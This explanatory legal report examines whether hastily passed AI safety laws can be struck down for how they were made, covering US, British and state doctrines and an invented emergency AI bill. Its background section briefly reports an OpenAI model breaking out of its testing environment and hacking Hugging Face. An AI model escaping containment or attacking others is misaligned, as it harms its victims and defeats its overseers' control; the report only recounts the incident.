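# Can AI laws passed in haste be struck down for how they were made?

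## How AI laws are fast-tracked and how they can be challenged

Legislatures sometimes pass laws much faster than normal, either through a formal urgency procedure or by waiving ordinary steps. Such fast-track legislation usually follows a shock, such as a terrorist attack, a bank failure or an epidemic. After a series of AI incidents in 2026, members of the US Congress began to call for similar speed on AI safety. Their calls raise the question of whether a court can strike down an AI law because the legislature passed it in a hurry.

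Courts rarely strike down a law for haste alone. Few constitutions say how many days a bill needs, and most judges are reluctant to set a number. But haste produces defects that some courts do act on. A chamber may skip a reading that the constitution requires, or the legislature may fail to consult people whom the constitution says it must hear. The government may also have almost no evidence to justify restricting someone's rights. Lawyers call a court's examination of how a legislature made a law, as distinct from what the law says, "process review". How far it goes varies enormously between countries.

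### The stages of a bill and the ways round them

Normally, a ministry or a sponsor's staff drafts a bill and consults the people it will affect. In some systems, they also publish an impact assessment, which is a study of the proposal's likely effects and alternatives. A member then introduces the bill, which in many legislatures counts as its first reading. A committee hears witnesses and amends the draft. The full chamber debates the committee's version, perhaps amends it again, and votes. If there is a second chamber, it repeats most of these steps, and the two must agree on identical wording before the head of state signs.

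All this often takes months. It also leaves a legislative record, made up of the hearings, reports, findings, debates and evidence that the legislature had before it. A judge who later asks why the law was necessary will look there for the answer.

One recent AI proposal followed a slow process. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, on 4 June and invited comments from experts, affected groups and the public before introducing a bill.

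Legislatures can speed up a bill in several ways. The most orderly is a formal urgency procedure. The US House of Representatives can suspend its rules by a two-thirds vote, which caps debate at 40 minutes and rules out floor amendments. The British government can ask the House of Commons to take every stage of a bill in a single day. Legislatures can also easily compress a bill's separate readings. Many constitutions and rulebooks require three readings on three different days, a safeguard from when a clerk read the bill aloud to members who had no copy. Clerks now mostly read out only the title, and a large enough majority can often hold all three readings in one sitting.

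Late substitute texts are harder for outsiders to spot. A sponsor offers an amendment that replaces the bill's entire text, sometimes hours before the vote. The bill keeps its number and its place in the queue, so it has officially had all its readings, even though the new text was not read at any of them. In the extreme form, called gut-and-replace, the new text is unrelated to the old one.

Sponsors can also attach a proposal to a bill that the legislature has to pass, such as a budget. Congress did this with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which coordinates federal AI research. It passed the act as one division of that year's large defense bill, overriding President Trump's veto of the whole bill.

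The steps before a bill is introduced are the easiest to skip because skipping them doesn't require a vote. For example, the European Commission proposed its Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the EU's AI Act, without a full impact assessment. Governments can also temporarily bypass the legislature. In many countries, the cabinet can issue decrees with the force of statute, and a US agency can publish an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, with public comment afterwards.

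### Which duties bind, and what a breach costs

Whether any of these shortcuts is unlawful depends on the source of the procedural duty it bypasses. Some duties are set by a constitution or, in the EU, by a treaty. The US Constitution requires both chambers to pass the same bill and present it to the president. Many US state constitutions require readings on separate days, and South Africa's constitution requires its legislatures to facilitate public involvement. Breaching one of these duties can make a law invalid, although some courts refuse to check whether a breach occurred.

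A chamber's own rules are weaker. A US House rule says members should have a bill's text for 72 hours before they consider it, but a simple majority can waive the rule. Courts mostly leave such rules to the chamber to enforce. Guidelines, such as the British government's consultation principles or the European Commission's guidance on better regulation, are weaker still. Ignoring them does not invalidate a statute, though a challenger may cite the lapse as a sign of carelessness. (Agencies, unlike legislatures, must follow ordinary statutes such as the US Administrative Procedure Act.) Releasing a bill's text at the last minute can therefore invalidate the law in one US state, while the same lapse can be an internal matter in Congress and a political embarrassment in the UK.

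A law is valid if a court will enforce it, and legitimate if people, including those who lost the vote, have good reason to accept it. LawAI, a legal research institute, referred to both when it praised the Obernolte–Trahan draft as the first serious attempt to handle frontier AI risk "in a transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way", but said Congress should not pass it in its current form.

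A law's legitimacy and its legal validity often differ. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cited a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Such broad support gives people a reason to accept a law, but it would not save a statute passed without a constitutionally required vote. *Newsweek* also quoted Representative Thomas Massie's complaint that technology executives write the laws that regulate them. If true, that is a serious objection to a law's legitimacy, but an American court would not strike the law down for it.

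### Who can sue, and when

A procedural defect has no legal effect until someone with the right to sue challenges it in court. In US federal courts, a plaintiff needs standing, meaning a concrete injury that the law causes and a judgment would repair. An AI developer ordered to stop work plainly has such an injury, and a developer facing a credible threat of such an order can often sue before it is issued. A senator who had no time to read the bill usually lacks standing. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court held that six members of Congress who had voted against the Line Item Veto Act could not challenge it.

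Elsewhere, outvoted legislators can challenge a law in court themselves. Sixty deputies or sixty senators can send a French bill to the Constitutional Council before the president signs it. A quarter of the members of the Bundestag can take a German statute to the Federal Constitutional Court. In South Africa, a third of the National Assembly can apply to the Constitutional Court within 30 days of the president's signature. Member states and the main EU institutions have two months to ask the Court of Justice to annul an EU law. A private company can seek annulment only if the law concerns it directly and individually, which is hard to show for a measure of general application. A company that cannot bring such a case can often still argue that the law was improperly made when defending itself against a regulator's fine.

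With few exceptions, the challenge comes after enactment, and in the United States it comes from someone the law harms. For an AI safety law, the obvious challengers are the large developers, but it is currently unclear whether they would sue. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the same day. A developer that wants limits in general could still sue over a particular one, and only one developer needs to bring a case.

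### The pressure for speed in late 2026

Events that summer prompted the calls for quick legislation. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users until the department lifted the controls later that month. In July an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Within days, two House members introduced a bill on shutting models down, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

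In September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly expressed fears about their own products. In a letter, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill, writing that "Congress cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies wrote to Senate leaders that the summer's incidents required a strong response.

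Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that no AI bill had a critical mass of support in mid-September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said the companies could police themselves, and President Trump called the issue a "hoax". *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed three AI bills, none with a timetable for a vote. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described another bill that Senate negotiators were still drafting. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that by the end of the month it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

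After Democrats won both chambers in the midterms, Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails fast once the new Congress meets in January. On 19 November, three House members released an outline of another safety bill. One of them, Don Beyer, said in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that Congress must act swiftly "and that we get it right". The sponsors are still taking advice on the text. Beyer also co-founded the new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with George Whitesides and Nathaniel Moran. Whitesides told Newsweek that AI is advancing faster than ever and that "Congress needs to move just as quickly".

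Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest, declaring AI a national emergency in a floor speech at the start of December. "I would rather be safe than sorry," he said (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The speech had no legal effect, because the National Emergencies Act gives the power to make such declarations to the president alone (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders plans to reintroduce the underlying bill in January.

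| Federal proposal | Sponsors | What it would do | Where it stands | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obernolte–Trahan bill | Obernolte, Trahan | Make large developers publish safety frameworks; override state laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft in June, bill in the House by September | Roll Call |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Require a shutdown capability; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | In the House since 23 July | Roll Call |
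| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Hawley, Blumenthal | Set up a federal program to assess and monitor advanced AI | Sponsors sought a vote in September | Solender |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September | Gioino |
| Kennedy kill switch bill | Kennedy | Require an AI kill switch | Introduction planned for mid-September | Stanciuc |
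| Senate negotiators' draft | Senate negotiators | Impose a duty of care; let the government block unsafe models; override state AI laws | Draft in September | Stan |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer | Require safety frameworks and incident reports; give emergency authority to stop dangerous models | Outline only, 19 November | Congresswoman Sara Jacobs |

As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these, nor any other statute on the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. It has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI fakes. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) recorded in June that the Senate had passed a bill giving victims of sexually explicit fakes a right to sue. On frontier models, the federal government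 has relied on executive action, including a June order that set up voluntary reviews, while California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws.

Another incident is more likely than a Democratic majority alone to produce a fast federal law. Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Solender observed that the two parties now legislate together most often in response to crises, and Congress is likely to skip procedural steps on a bill it takes up in the week after a disaster.

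### The sample bill

The legal doctrines are easier to compare on one set of facts. The sample bill is an invented emergency AI law, and these are its features:

- A member introduces it after an AI incident, and the legislature passes it in nine days.
- There is one hearing, which lasts two hours.
- The evening before the vote, the sponsors circulate a 40-page substitute text.
- Nobody prepares an impact assessment.
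- The law lets a regulator suspend a frontier AI training run, the long computation that produces a new model, for up to 90 days. A developer that disobeys must pay a fine.

The country is left open, because the same facts fare very differently under different constitutions.

This scenario is plausible. Some emergency laws have taken less than nine days: President Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act in 2001 three days after its introduction in the House, and the United Kingdom's Coronavirus Act 2020 took six. The power also closely resembles one in the AI Kill Switch Act. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) explains that the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm. Roll Call reported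 that the fine for defying a shutdown order would be up to $20 million a day. The real bill, however, has been public since July, so people have had months to object to its wording.

The substitute text is probably the sample bill's worst feature, because it also undermines the hearing. The legislature heard two hours of testimony on the original version and then replaced it, so the legislative record contains no evidence on the 40 pages that became law.

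Constitutional cases often take a year or more, by which time the 90-day suspension would be over and the developer would have resumed or abandoned the training run. The developer would therefore ask for an interim order blocking the suspension during the case. The judge would have to decide within days or weeks, probably with the incident still in the news, whether the objections to how the bill was passed looked strong enough to justify letting the training continue.

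## Courts that decline to look behind an enacted law

If Congress passed the sample bill, a developer could complain to a federal judge about the nine days, the two-hour hearing and the late substitute text. The judge would almost certainly reject these complaints without taking evidence. Federal courts in the United States rarely examine how Congress passed a law, and British courts almost never examine how Parliament did.

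American judges rely mainly on the enrolled-bill rule, under which a court treats the signed, authenticated text of a law as proof that the legislature properly passed it. The rule has exceptions whose limits are in dispute. In November 2026 a federal appeals court held that the House of Representatives had passed a $1.7 trillion spending act unconstitutionally, because most of the members who voted were not in the room.

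### The enrolled-bill rule

After both chambers pass a bill, clerks print a final copy, called the enrolled bill. The presiding officers of the House and Senate sign it and send it to the president. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), the Supreme Court decided how much those signatures prove.

The case began when a Chicago department store and other importers objected to paying duties under the Tariff Act of 1890. They argued that the whole act was void because the president had signed a different text from the one Congress passed. According to the chambers' journals, committee reports and other congressional papers, the bill Congress passed included a section on tobacco tax rebates that was missing from the enrolled copy the president signed.

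The importers argued that the journals the Constitution requires each chamber to keep are the official record of what Congress did, so a court must check a statute against them. Justice John Marshall Harlan, writing for the Court, rejected this because the Constitution doesn't make the journals the test of whether a bill passed. Congress may choose how to authenticate its bills, he wrote, and it had chosen the signatures of its presiding officers. Those signatures are how the two chambers formally tell the president that they have passed the text. Once the president has approved it, a litigant may not use journals or committee papers to dispute that Congress passed it. The Court therefore never decided whether someone had dropped the tobacco section.

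Harlan also gave practical reasons. He thought that courts owe respect to a coequal branch of government, and that the chance of two presiding officers conspiring to pass off a false text was "too remote to be seriously considered". He also worried that, under the importers' theory, any statute that merchants, taxpayers and officials rely on could be invalidated because of a gap in a clerk's notes.

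Strictly, this is a rule of evidence. The Constitution still requires both chambers to pass the same text, but a challenger can't use the obvious documents to prove they didn't. The Deficit Reduction Act of 2005 shows how firmly courts apply the rule. The Senate voted to limit certain Medicare equipment rental payments to 13 months. A clerk wrote 36 months in the copy sent to the House, which passed that version. Before the president signed the bill, a clerk changed the number back to 13. The difference was worth about $2 billion, and the House had never voted for the text that became law. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, applied *Marshall Field* and refused to consider the discrepancy.

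### The constitutional limits that courts still enforce

On the same day in 1892, the Supreme Court did examine how the House had passed a bill. The Constitution sets the quorum, the minimum number of members needed to do business, at a majority of each chamber. Members of the House minority exploited this by sitting in the chamber and refusing to vote, so that the votes cast fell short of a quorum. In 1890 the House adopted a rule that let the Speaker count these silent members too. Under that rule, it passed a tariff bill on worsted cloth with 138 votes in favor, 3 against and 189 members not voting. The 141 votes cast were well short of a majority, but the Speaker reached 212 by counting the silent members in the chamber.

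In *United States v. Ballin*, an importer argued that the House had lacked a quorum when it passed an act, because its rule counted members who were present but did not vote. The Supreme Court upheld both the rule and the act. It said that each chamber may set its own procedure, provided that its rules do not ignore constitutional restraints or violate fundamental rights, and that they bear a reasonable relation to their purpose. Within those limits, courts may not consider whether a rule is wise. The Constitution requires a majority to be present, and counting the members in the room is a reasonable way to establish that.

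*Ballin* lets a judge compare a chamber's rule with the Constitution, but not with good legislative practice. The outcome of any challenge to a hurried federal law depends mostly on that distinction.

*United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990) extended judicial review to the Origination Clause, which says that bills for raising revenue must begin in the House. A man convicted of immigration misdemeanors challenged a $25 charge that went into a fund for crime victims, arguing that it was a revenue measure that had begun in the Senate. The government replied that the courts should leave such questions to Congress. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a law passed in violation of the Origination Clause deserves no more immunity than one that violates the First Amendment. The man still lost, because the charge paid for a particular program rather than the government generally.

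In the fourth footnote of that opinion, the majority wrote that *Marshall Field* does not apply where "a constitutional provision is implicated". But the importers in 1892 had also relied on a constitutional provision, the one that requires both chambers to pass the same bill. Read literally, the footnote would leave little of the enrolled-bill rule. Justice Antonin Scalia, who agreed only with the result, wanted judges to accept an enrolled bill's statement of which chamber it originated in, just as they would accept Congress's statement that a quorum had passed it. In the Public Citizen case, the D.C. Circuit thought it implausible that the Supreme Court had meant to overrule *Marshall Field* in two sentences of "an obscure footnote". The footnote has left lower courts to decide which constitutional claims are exempt from the rule.

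### The Texas proxy-voting case

Their most important attempt concerns proxy voting, which the House adopted as an emergency procedure in May 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic. An absent member could vote through a colleague named in a signed letter, and the House counted both members toward the quorum. The House was still using proxy voting on 23 December 2022, when it passed the Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2023 by 225 votes to 201. Of the 427 members who recorded a vote, 226 did so by proxy. Representative Chip Roy of Texas asked how the House could have a quorum with so many members away. The presiding member answered that the proxies counted under the House's rules.

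In *State of Texas v. Department of Justice et al* (2024), Texas challenged two parts of the act: the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which gives pregnant employees stronger legal protections and binds Texas as an employer, and a $20 million immigration pilot program. A federal trial judge in the Northern District of Texas found that the state had standing to challenge only the first. The judge ruled that the enrolled-bill rule did not apply, because the case depended on a clear constitutional limit and did not require choosing between conflicting legislative records. The judge then held that absent members cannot count toward a quorum, and barred the federal government from enforcing the pregnancy provisions against Texas.

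The government appealed to the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. In *Texas v. Bondi* (2025), Judge James Graves wrote for two of the three judges who first heard the appeal. He agreed with the trial judge about the enrolled-bill rule but disagreed about the quorum.

On the enrolled-bill rule, Graves separated disputes of fact from questions of law. The importers in *Marshall Field* wanted a court to examine congressional papers and decide which text had passed. Texas's case required no such inquiry, because the Congressional Record listed the proxies, a House resolution set out how to count them, and both sides agreed that a majority had not been physically present. The only open question was whether the Constitution allows a chamber to count absent members, which is the kind of question courts ordinarily decide. If the rule applied anyway, Graves reasoned, the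 court would have to treat as true something that both parties knew to be false.

The government pointed out that three other appeals courts had used the enrolled-bill rule to dismiss quorum challenges. Graves replied that those challenges would have needed a factual investigation. In one, the defendant had relied on gaps and vague passages in the Congressional Record to argue that too few members were present. *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), a Supreme Court case about presidential appointments, supports the same distinction. The Court said it would not hear an argument that a quorum was missing in fact when the Senate's journal recorded one "under a valid Senate rule". Texas, by contrast, was disputing whether the House's rule was valid.

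Graves then found that the text of the Quorum Clause does not require physical presence. Texas relied on the next part of the clause, which lets a chamber compel absent members to attend. Graves thought this argument assumed that attendance had to be physical, since a chamber that met online could compel its members to log on. The Washington Times (2026) also quoted the opinion's conclusion that the proxy rule satisfied the other limits in *Ballin* because it violated nobody's fundamental rights and was reasonably related to majority rule.

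Five months later, in January 2026, the full Fifth Circuit agreed to rehear the case and vacated that decision, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Congress Covid Proxy Vote Gets Full Fifth Circuit Review* (2026). At the hearing in May, Sean Janda of the Justice Department argued that the clause exists to stop a minority from legislating against the will of the majority, and that a majority had taken part in this vote, wherever its members were. Janda added that judges don't have to gather in one room to vote on an opinion, Courthouse News reported.

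On 20 November 2026 the full court ruled for Texas by nine votes to eight. Judge Cory Wilson (2026), who had dissented from the panel's decision, wrote the majority opinion in *Texas v. Blanche*. Like the panel, Wilson found that the enrolled-bill rule was no obstacle, because Texas's claim involved no dispute of fact about how the act passed. But Wilson disagreed with the panel on the quorum, concluding that the text, the original understanding and the practice of Congress since the founding all showed that members must actually be present. Both judges relied on *Ballin*. Graves had stressed that the Supreme Court asked for "presence" without adding "physical", while Wilson read the same passage as an express holding that members have to be there. Wilson's reading is more natural, since *Ballin* was about people sitting in a chamber, though nobody in 1892 had reason to consider remote attendance.

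In a two-sentence dissent, Judge Catharina Haynes objected to the court overriding the House in this area at all. Graves wrote a longer dissent, calling the ruling "illogical, inexplicable, and invalid", as quoted in Raymond (2026), *US House unconstitutionally passed spending bill in 2022, court rules*. Graves accused the majority of inventing the physical-presence requirement and asked why a court that found the whole act improperly passed would block only a small part of it, and only for Texas.

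The quorum holding is fragile because the vote was close. The point about disputed facts is more secure, because Graves and Wilson both accepted it though they disagreed about nearly everything else. But the ruling binds federal courts in only three states, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of *Munoz-Flores* is much less favorable to challengers. The losing side has until 18 February 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, unless a justice extends the deadline. The Court usually reviews decisions that hold a federal statute unconstitutional.

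### Voice votes and unanimous consent

A strict presence requirement could in theory threaten many other laws, because Congress does much of its business without a roll call, when the chamber may be almost empty. In a voice vote, members call out "aye" or "no" and the chair judges which side is larger. Under unanimous consent, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if nobody does, declares the measure passed. Graves recorded that the government had warned the three-judge panel of the disruption that would follow if litigants could overturn statutes by alleging that a quorum was missing.

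Graves had based his main historical argument in 2025 on unanimous consent, which the Senate has used since 1789, when several signers of the Constitution were senators. Senator Mitch McConnell told the court in a brief that the presiding officer is often the only person present. Senators have used the procedure to pass the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, to confirm 69 Supreme Court justices and, in a single day, to promote 422 military officers. Graves inferred that the framers could not have understood the Quorum Clause to require physical presence.

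The trial judge's reasoning already protected these laws: once a chamber has established a quorum, it may presume that the quorum continues until a member questions it. Unanimous consent relies on that presumption. In December 2022, however, the House held a roll call, which showed that most of those voting were absent. The full court upheld the trial judge's decision, and Wilson likewise emphasized that nobody disputed the absence of a physical majority. Someone challenging a voice vote would have to prove who was in the chamber, and under *Noel Canning* judges should not try to determine that.

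Because of this distinction, leaders who want to pass an emergency bill quickly now have a legal reason to avoid making a record. The House put its law at risk by openly recording that 226 members were away. If it had passed the same bill on a voice vote with 20 people in the room, the law would almost certainly have survived.

Members of Congress can pass a bill with few members present only if their colleagues cooperate. One senator can block unanimous consent, and one House member can point out that there is no quorum. In March 2020, Representative Thomas Massie tried to force a recorded vote on the $2 trillion CARES Act, the main pandemic relief law. House leaders had anticipated this and brought enough members back to Washington to make a quorum. The bill then passed on a voice vote.

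### The stricter British rule

British courts have less room to intervene because judges have no written constitution to hold Parliament to. In *Edinburgh and Dalkeith Railway v Wauchope* (1842), a landowner complained that Parliament had passed a private act (one that applies to particular people or places) affecting his rights without notifying him. The House of Lords, then the highest court, said that judges can look only at the parliamentary roll, the official record of acts. If the roll shows that both Houses passed an act and the monarch assented, no court may ask what happened during its passage.

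*British Railways Board v Pickin* (1974) tested this rule against an allegation of fraud. George Pickin had bought a strip of land beside a disused railway. Under an 1836 statute, the track bed would have gone to the neighboring landowners when the line closed, but a private act of 1968 gave it to the Railways Board. Pickin alleged that the Board had obtained the act by misleading Parliament and had failed to notify the people affected. The Court of Appeal was willing to let the claim go to trial, but the House of Lords unanimously refused.

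Part of the reason was parliamentary privilege. Article 9 of the Bill of Rights 1689 forbids any court to question "proceedings in Parliament". To try Pickin's claim, a judge would have had to hear evidence on what the Board told a parliamentary committee and whether it affected the outcome. Parliament might have held its own inquiry and reached a different conclusion, putting it in open conflict with the court. The British rule is wider than the American rule in *Marshall Field*, which restricts what a challenger may use as proof. Under *Pickin*, a court may not inquire at all, even if the challenger can prove everything.

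*Jackson v Attorney General* (2005) suggested a limit to this rule. The Parliament Act 1911 lets the House of Commons pass most bills without the consent of the House of Lords after a delay. In 1949 Parliament used that procedure to shorten the delay, and in 2004 it used the shortened version to ban hunting with dogs. Supporters of hunting argued that the 1949 act was invalid and that the ban was therefore invalid too. They lost, but nine judges considered the argument in full. Lord Bingham explained that *Pickin* had involved the internal workings of Parliament, whereas the hunting case raised the legal question of whether the 1911 act permitted the Commons to legislate in this way. The Fifth Circuit made much the same distinction 21 years later.

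Several judges in *Jackson* also indicated that a court would not enforce an act passed by the Commons alone to extend the life of a Parliament beyond five years, because the 1911 act excludes such bills. Lord Steyn went further and suggested that courts might have to reconsider parliamentary supremacy if Parliament tried to abolish judicial review.

None of this would help opponents of a rushed AI act. The Parliament Acts procedure takes at least a year for an ordinary bill, so a government in a hurry needs the Lords' consent. If the Lords agreed, the sample bill would join the parliamentary roll like any other act, and a British court would enforce it regardless of how little time Parliament had to read it. Steyn's remarks concern what a law does, and a temporary power to suspend AI training is very different from the kind of law he had in mind.

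### The arguments for judicial restraint

Ittai Bar-Siman-Tov, an Israeli legal scholar, is among the best-known critics of this restraint. He criticized the enrolled-bill rule in *Legislative Supremacy in the United States?* (2009) and the wider reluctance to examine how laws are made in *The Puzzling Resistance to Judicial Review of the Legislative Process* (2011). He mainly argues that judges who readily strike down laws for their content have no good reason to be more timid about procedure.

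Defenders of restraint argue that courts should respect the legislature as a coequal branch and not intrude on how it passes laws. Bar-Siman-Tov replies that reviewing a law's content intrudes more, because it can prevent the legislature from having the law it wants, whereas a legislature that loses on procedure can pass the same text again properly. He also thinks *Marshall Field* respects the wrong people, because it gives two presiding officers the last word on whether Congress followed the Constitution, and those officers often belong to the leadership that was pushing the bill.

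The second point is persuasive, but the first, that Congress can pass the law again, depends on timing. The party that passed the 2022 spending act lost its House majority eleven days later, and the ruling came almost four years after the vote. By then, passing it again would have required a new majority in both chambers and a president willing to sign. An emergency AI law would face the same problem if the alarm that got it passed had since faded.

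Harlan's worry about certainty is still the most practical argument for restraint. Federal prisoners have repeatedly claimed that the House lacked a quorum when it voted on the bill that gives federal trial courts power over criminal cases. If a court allowed one of them to prove it, decades of convictions would be in doubt. Bar-Siman-Tov answers that reviewing a law's content creates uncertainty too. A court can strike down an old and familiar statute for restricting speech, and people have come to accept that risk.

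The comparison is inexact because a law that restricts speech usually does so in one or two sections, and a court can often leave the rest alone. A missing quorum affects the whole act, including parts that nobody objects to, which is what troubled Graves about the Texas ruling. A court can limit the damage through its choice of remedy, as the Fifth Circuit did, but it must then explain why an invalid act still binds everyone else.

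In 1892 it was also hard to prove what Congress had done. A court would have had to rely on journals and loose papers, so Harlan had reason to trust the signed copy more. Bar-Siman-Tov argues that this reasoning is out of date. Congress now publishes its texts electronically and televises its debates, so a judge can often easily establish what happened. The Medicare error also shows that presiding officers sometimes sign a text that one chamber never passed, even without a conspiracy.

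Better records can help a judge check for mismatched texts and verify head counts, but they don't help much with complaints about haste. A video can prove that a debate lasted 40 minutes, but a judge would still need a standard for deciding that 40 minutes was too short. Some courts abroad have tried to develop such a standard, but American federal courts have not, and the Constitution gives them very little to base one on.

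### The sample bill as an act of Congress

A federal court would consider a procedural objection to the sample bill only if the Constitution contains a relevant requirement and the challenger can show a breach without contradicting the enrolled bill. Objections based on the bill's actual defects fail the first condition. A rushed bill could easily be open to the other objections in the table.

| Objection | Relevant constitutional requirement | Would a federal court consider it? |
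|---|---|---|
| Congress took only nine days | None | No |
| There was one two-hour hearing | None | No |
| Members got the 40-page text the evening before | None | No |
| Nobody prepared an impact assessment | None | No |
| A roll call shows that most members were absent | Quorum Clause | Yes in the Fifth Circuit; unsettled elsewhere |
| The House and Senate passed different wording | Both chambers must pass the same bill | Probably not, because of the enrolled-bill rule |
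| The bill raises general revenue and began in the Senate | Origination Clause | Yes |
| The president neither signed the bill nor let it become law unsigned, and Congress did not override a veto | Presentment Clause | Yes |

The Constitution does not mention committee hearings, set a minimum time for debate, or require anyone to read a bill. It lets each chamber determine its own rules, which the chamber can waive as easily as it made them. The developer might try *Ballin*'s third limit and argue that a rule allowing a vote on unread text has no reasonable relation to lawmaking. But such a rule plainly serves its purpose of passing an urgent bill quickly. Whether Congress should have slowed down is a question about the wisdom of the rule, which *Ballin* leaves to Congress.

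The 2022 spending act is good evidence that these defects matter little in federal court. It ran to more than 4,000 pages, and congressional leaders released the text three days before the final House vote, substituting it for the text of an unrelated bill about agencies' performance goals. Hardly anyone who voted on it can have read it all. Texas had every incentive to use any argument that might work, yet it based its case on how many members were physically present rather than on these defects.

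A mistake in the text would be more serious than the lack of debate, but no easier to challenge. If a 40-page substitute is finished the evening before the vote, a clerk could well send the Senate an earlier version. Suppose the House voted for a 90-day limit on suspensions and the Senate for 60 days, and the presiding officers signed the 90-day text. Under *Marshall Field* and the Public Citizen decision, a developer still suspended on day 61 could not use the chambers' records to show that the Senate had never agreed to 90 days. If the government admitted the discrepancy, the developer could cite *Texas v. Blanche*, but the D.C. Circuit has applied the *Marshall Field* rule to this kind of mismatch.

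The Origination Clause would matter only if the sponsors added a tax. The sample bill's fine punishes disobedience, and a fee that paid for the new regulator would resemble the charge in *Munoz-Flores*. But a bill containing a general tax on computing power would have to begin in the House. The Senate can get around this by replacing the text of a bill that the House has already passed. It did so with the Affordable Care Act of 2010, using a House bill about tax credits for homebuyers. The D.C. Circuit rejected an Origination Clause challenge to that law in 2014 because raising revenue was not its main purpose. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, thought it was a revenue bill but would have upheld it because it had begun in the House.

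The Texas ruling would matter most if the AI incident kept members away from Washington, for example by disrupting air travel. The House might then bring back proxy voting to pass the sample bill. A developer based in Texas could sue there and ask for an immediate order blocking the 90-day suspension, with a recent precedent and an undisputed roll call in its favor. If the members reached the Capitol, the developer would have no procedural argument worth making in federal court and would have to challenge the law's content. It might do better against a state AI law, since many state constitutions regulate how a bill must pass and some state courts will look behind the signed text.

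## Reading, notice and single-subject rules in US states

State constitutions often set how many times a chamber must read a bill, how long members must have the final version before a vote and how many subjects one bill may cover. These rules matter for AI because the states have passed most US AI law, including Colorado's broad AI Act of 2024 and the frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois.

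Most of these rules date from the nineteenth century. Legislators had given railroads and banks valuable privileges in bills that few members had read, and voters responded by adding procedural rules to their state constitutions. Unlike the 72-hour rule in the US House, these rules usually can't be waived by a simple majority. But they have legal force only if a court will enforce them, and many state courts still follow a version of the enrolled-bill rule.

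Anyone challenging a law under these rules normally has to sue in state court. In *Pennhurst State School and Hospital v. Halderman* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that federal courts may not order state officials to obey state law. Opponents of state AI laws have often preferred federal court, where they rely on federal rights. For example, the challengers of AB 2839, California's law on election deepfakes, argued that it violated their right to free speech.

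### Hawaii's ruling on gut-and-replace

Hawaii's constitution requires a bill to pass three readings in each house on separate days. The legislature's rules let a clerk read only the title, and legislators took this to mean they could replace the rest of the bill halfway through the readings.

In January 2018 a senator introduced a bill requiring the prison system to report each year on how released prisoners were doing. The Senate passed it after three readings. At a House committee hearing, the public safety department, the ACLU and several other groups testified, mostly in favor. The committee then recommended, without explanation, replacing the whole text with another bill's requirement that new state buildings include hurricane shelters. The House passed that version. A conference committee weakened the requirement to a duty to consider hurricane resistance when designing new public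 schools, and both chambers approved the change on 1 May. By then the Senate had read the bill four times, but only one of those readings came after its subject changed to hurricanes.

The League of Women Voters and Common Cause sued, though neither opposed making schools hurricane-proof. In *League of Women Voters of Honolulu v. State of Hawaiʻi* (2021), Justice Paula Nakayama wrote for three of the five judges. She let the groups sue because they had a long-standing interest in how the legislature makes laws, which would probably not have been enough in federal court. She held the act void, ruling that the three readings must start again if an amendment changes a bill's purpose so much that it no longer relates to the original.

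Her test is whether the amendment is "germane", which Hawaii's courts had used since 1914 to decide whether a bill covered a single subject. An amendment is germane if it has a "common tie" or "close alliance" with the original bill. Prison statistics and hurricane shelters had neither, but the change from shelters to hurricane-resistant schools was germane and would not have restarted the readings.

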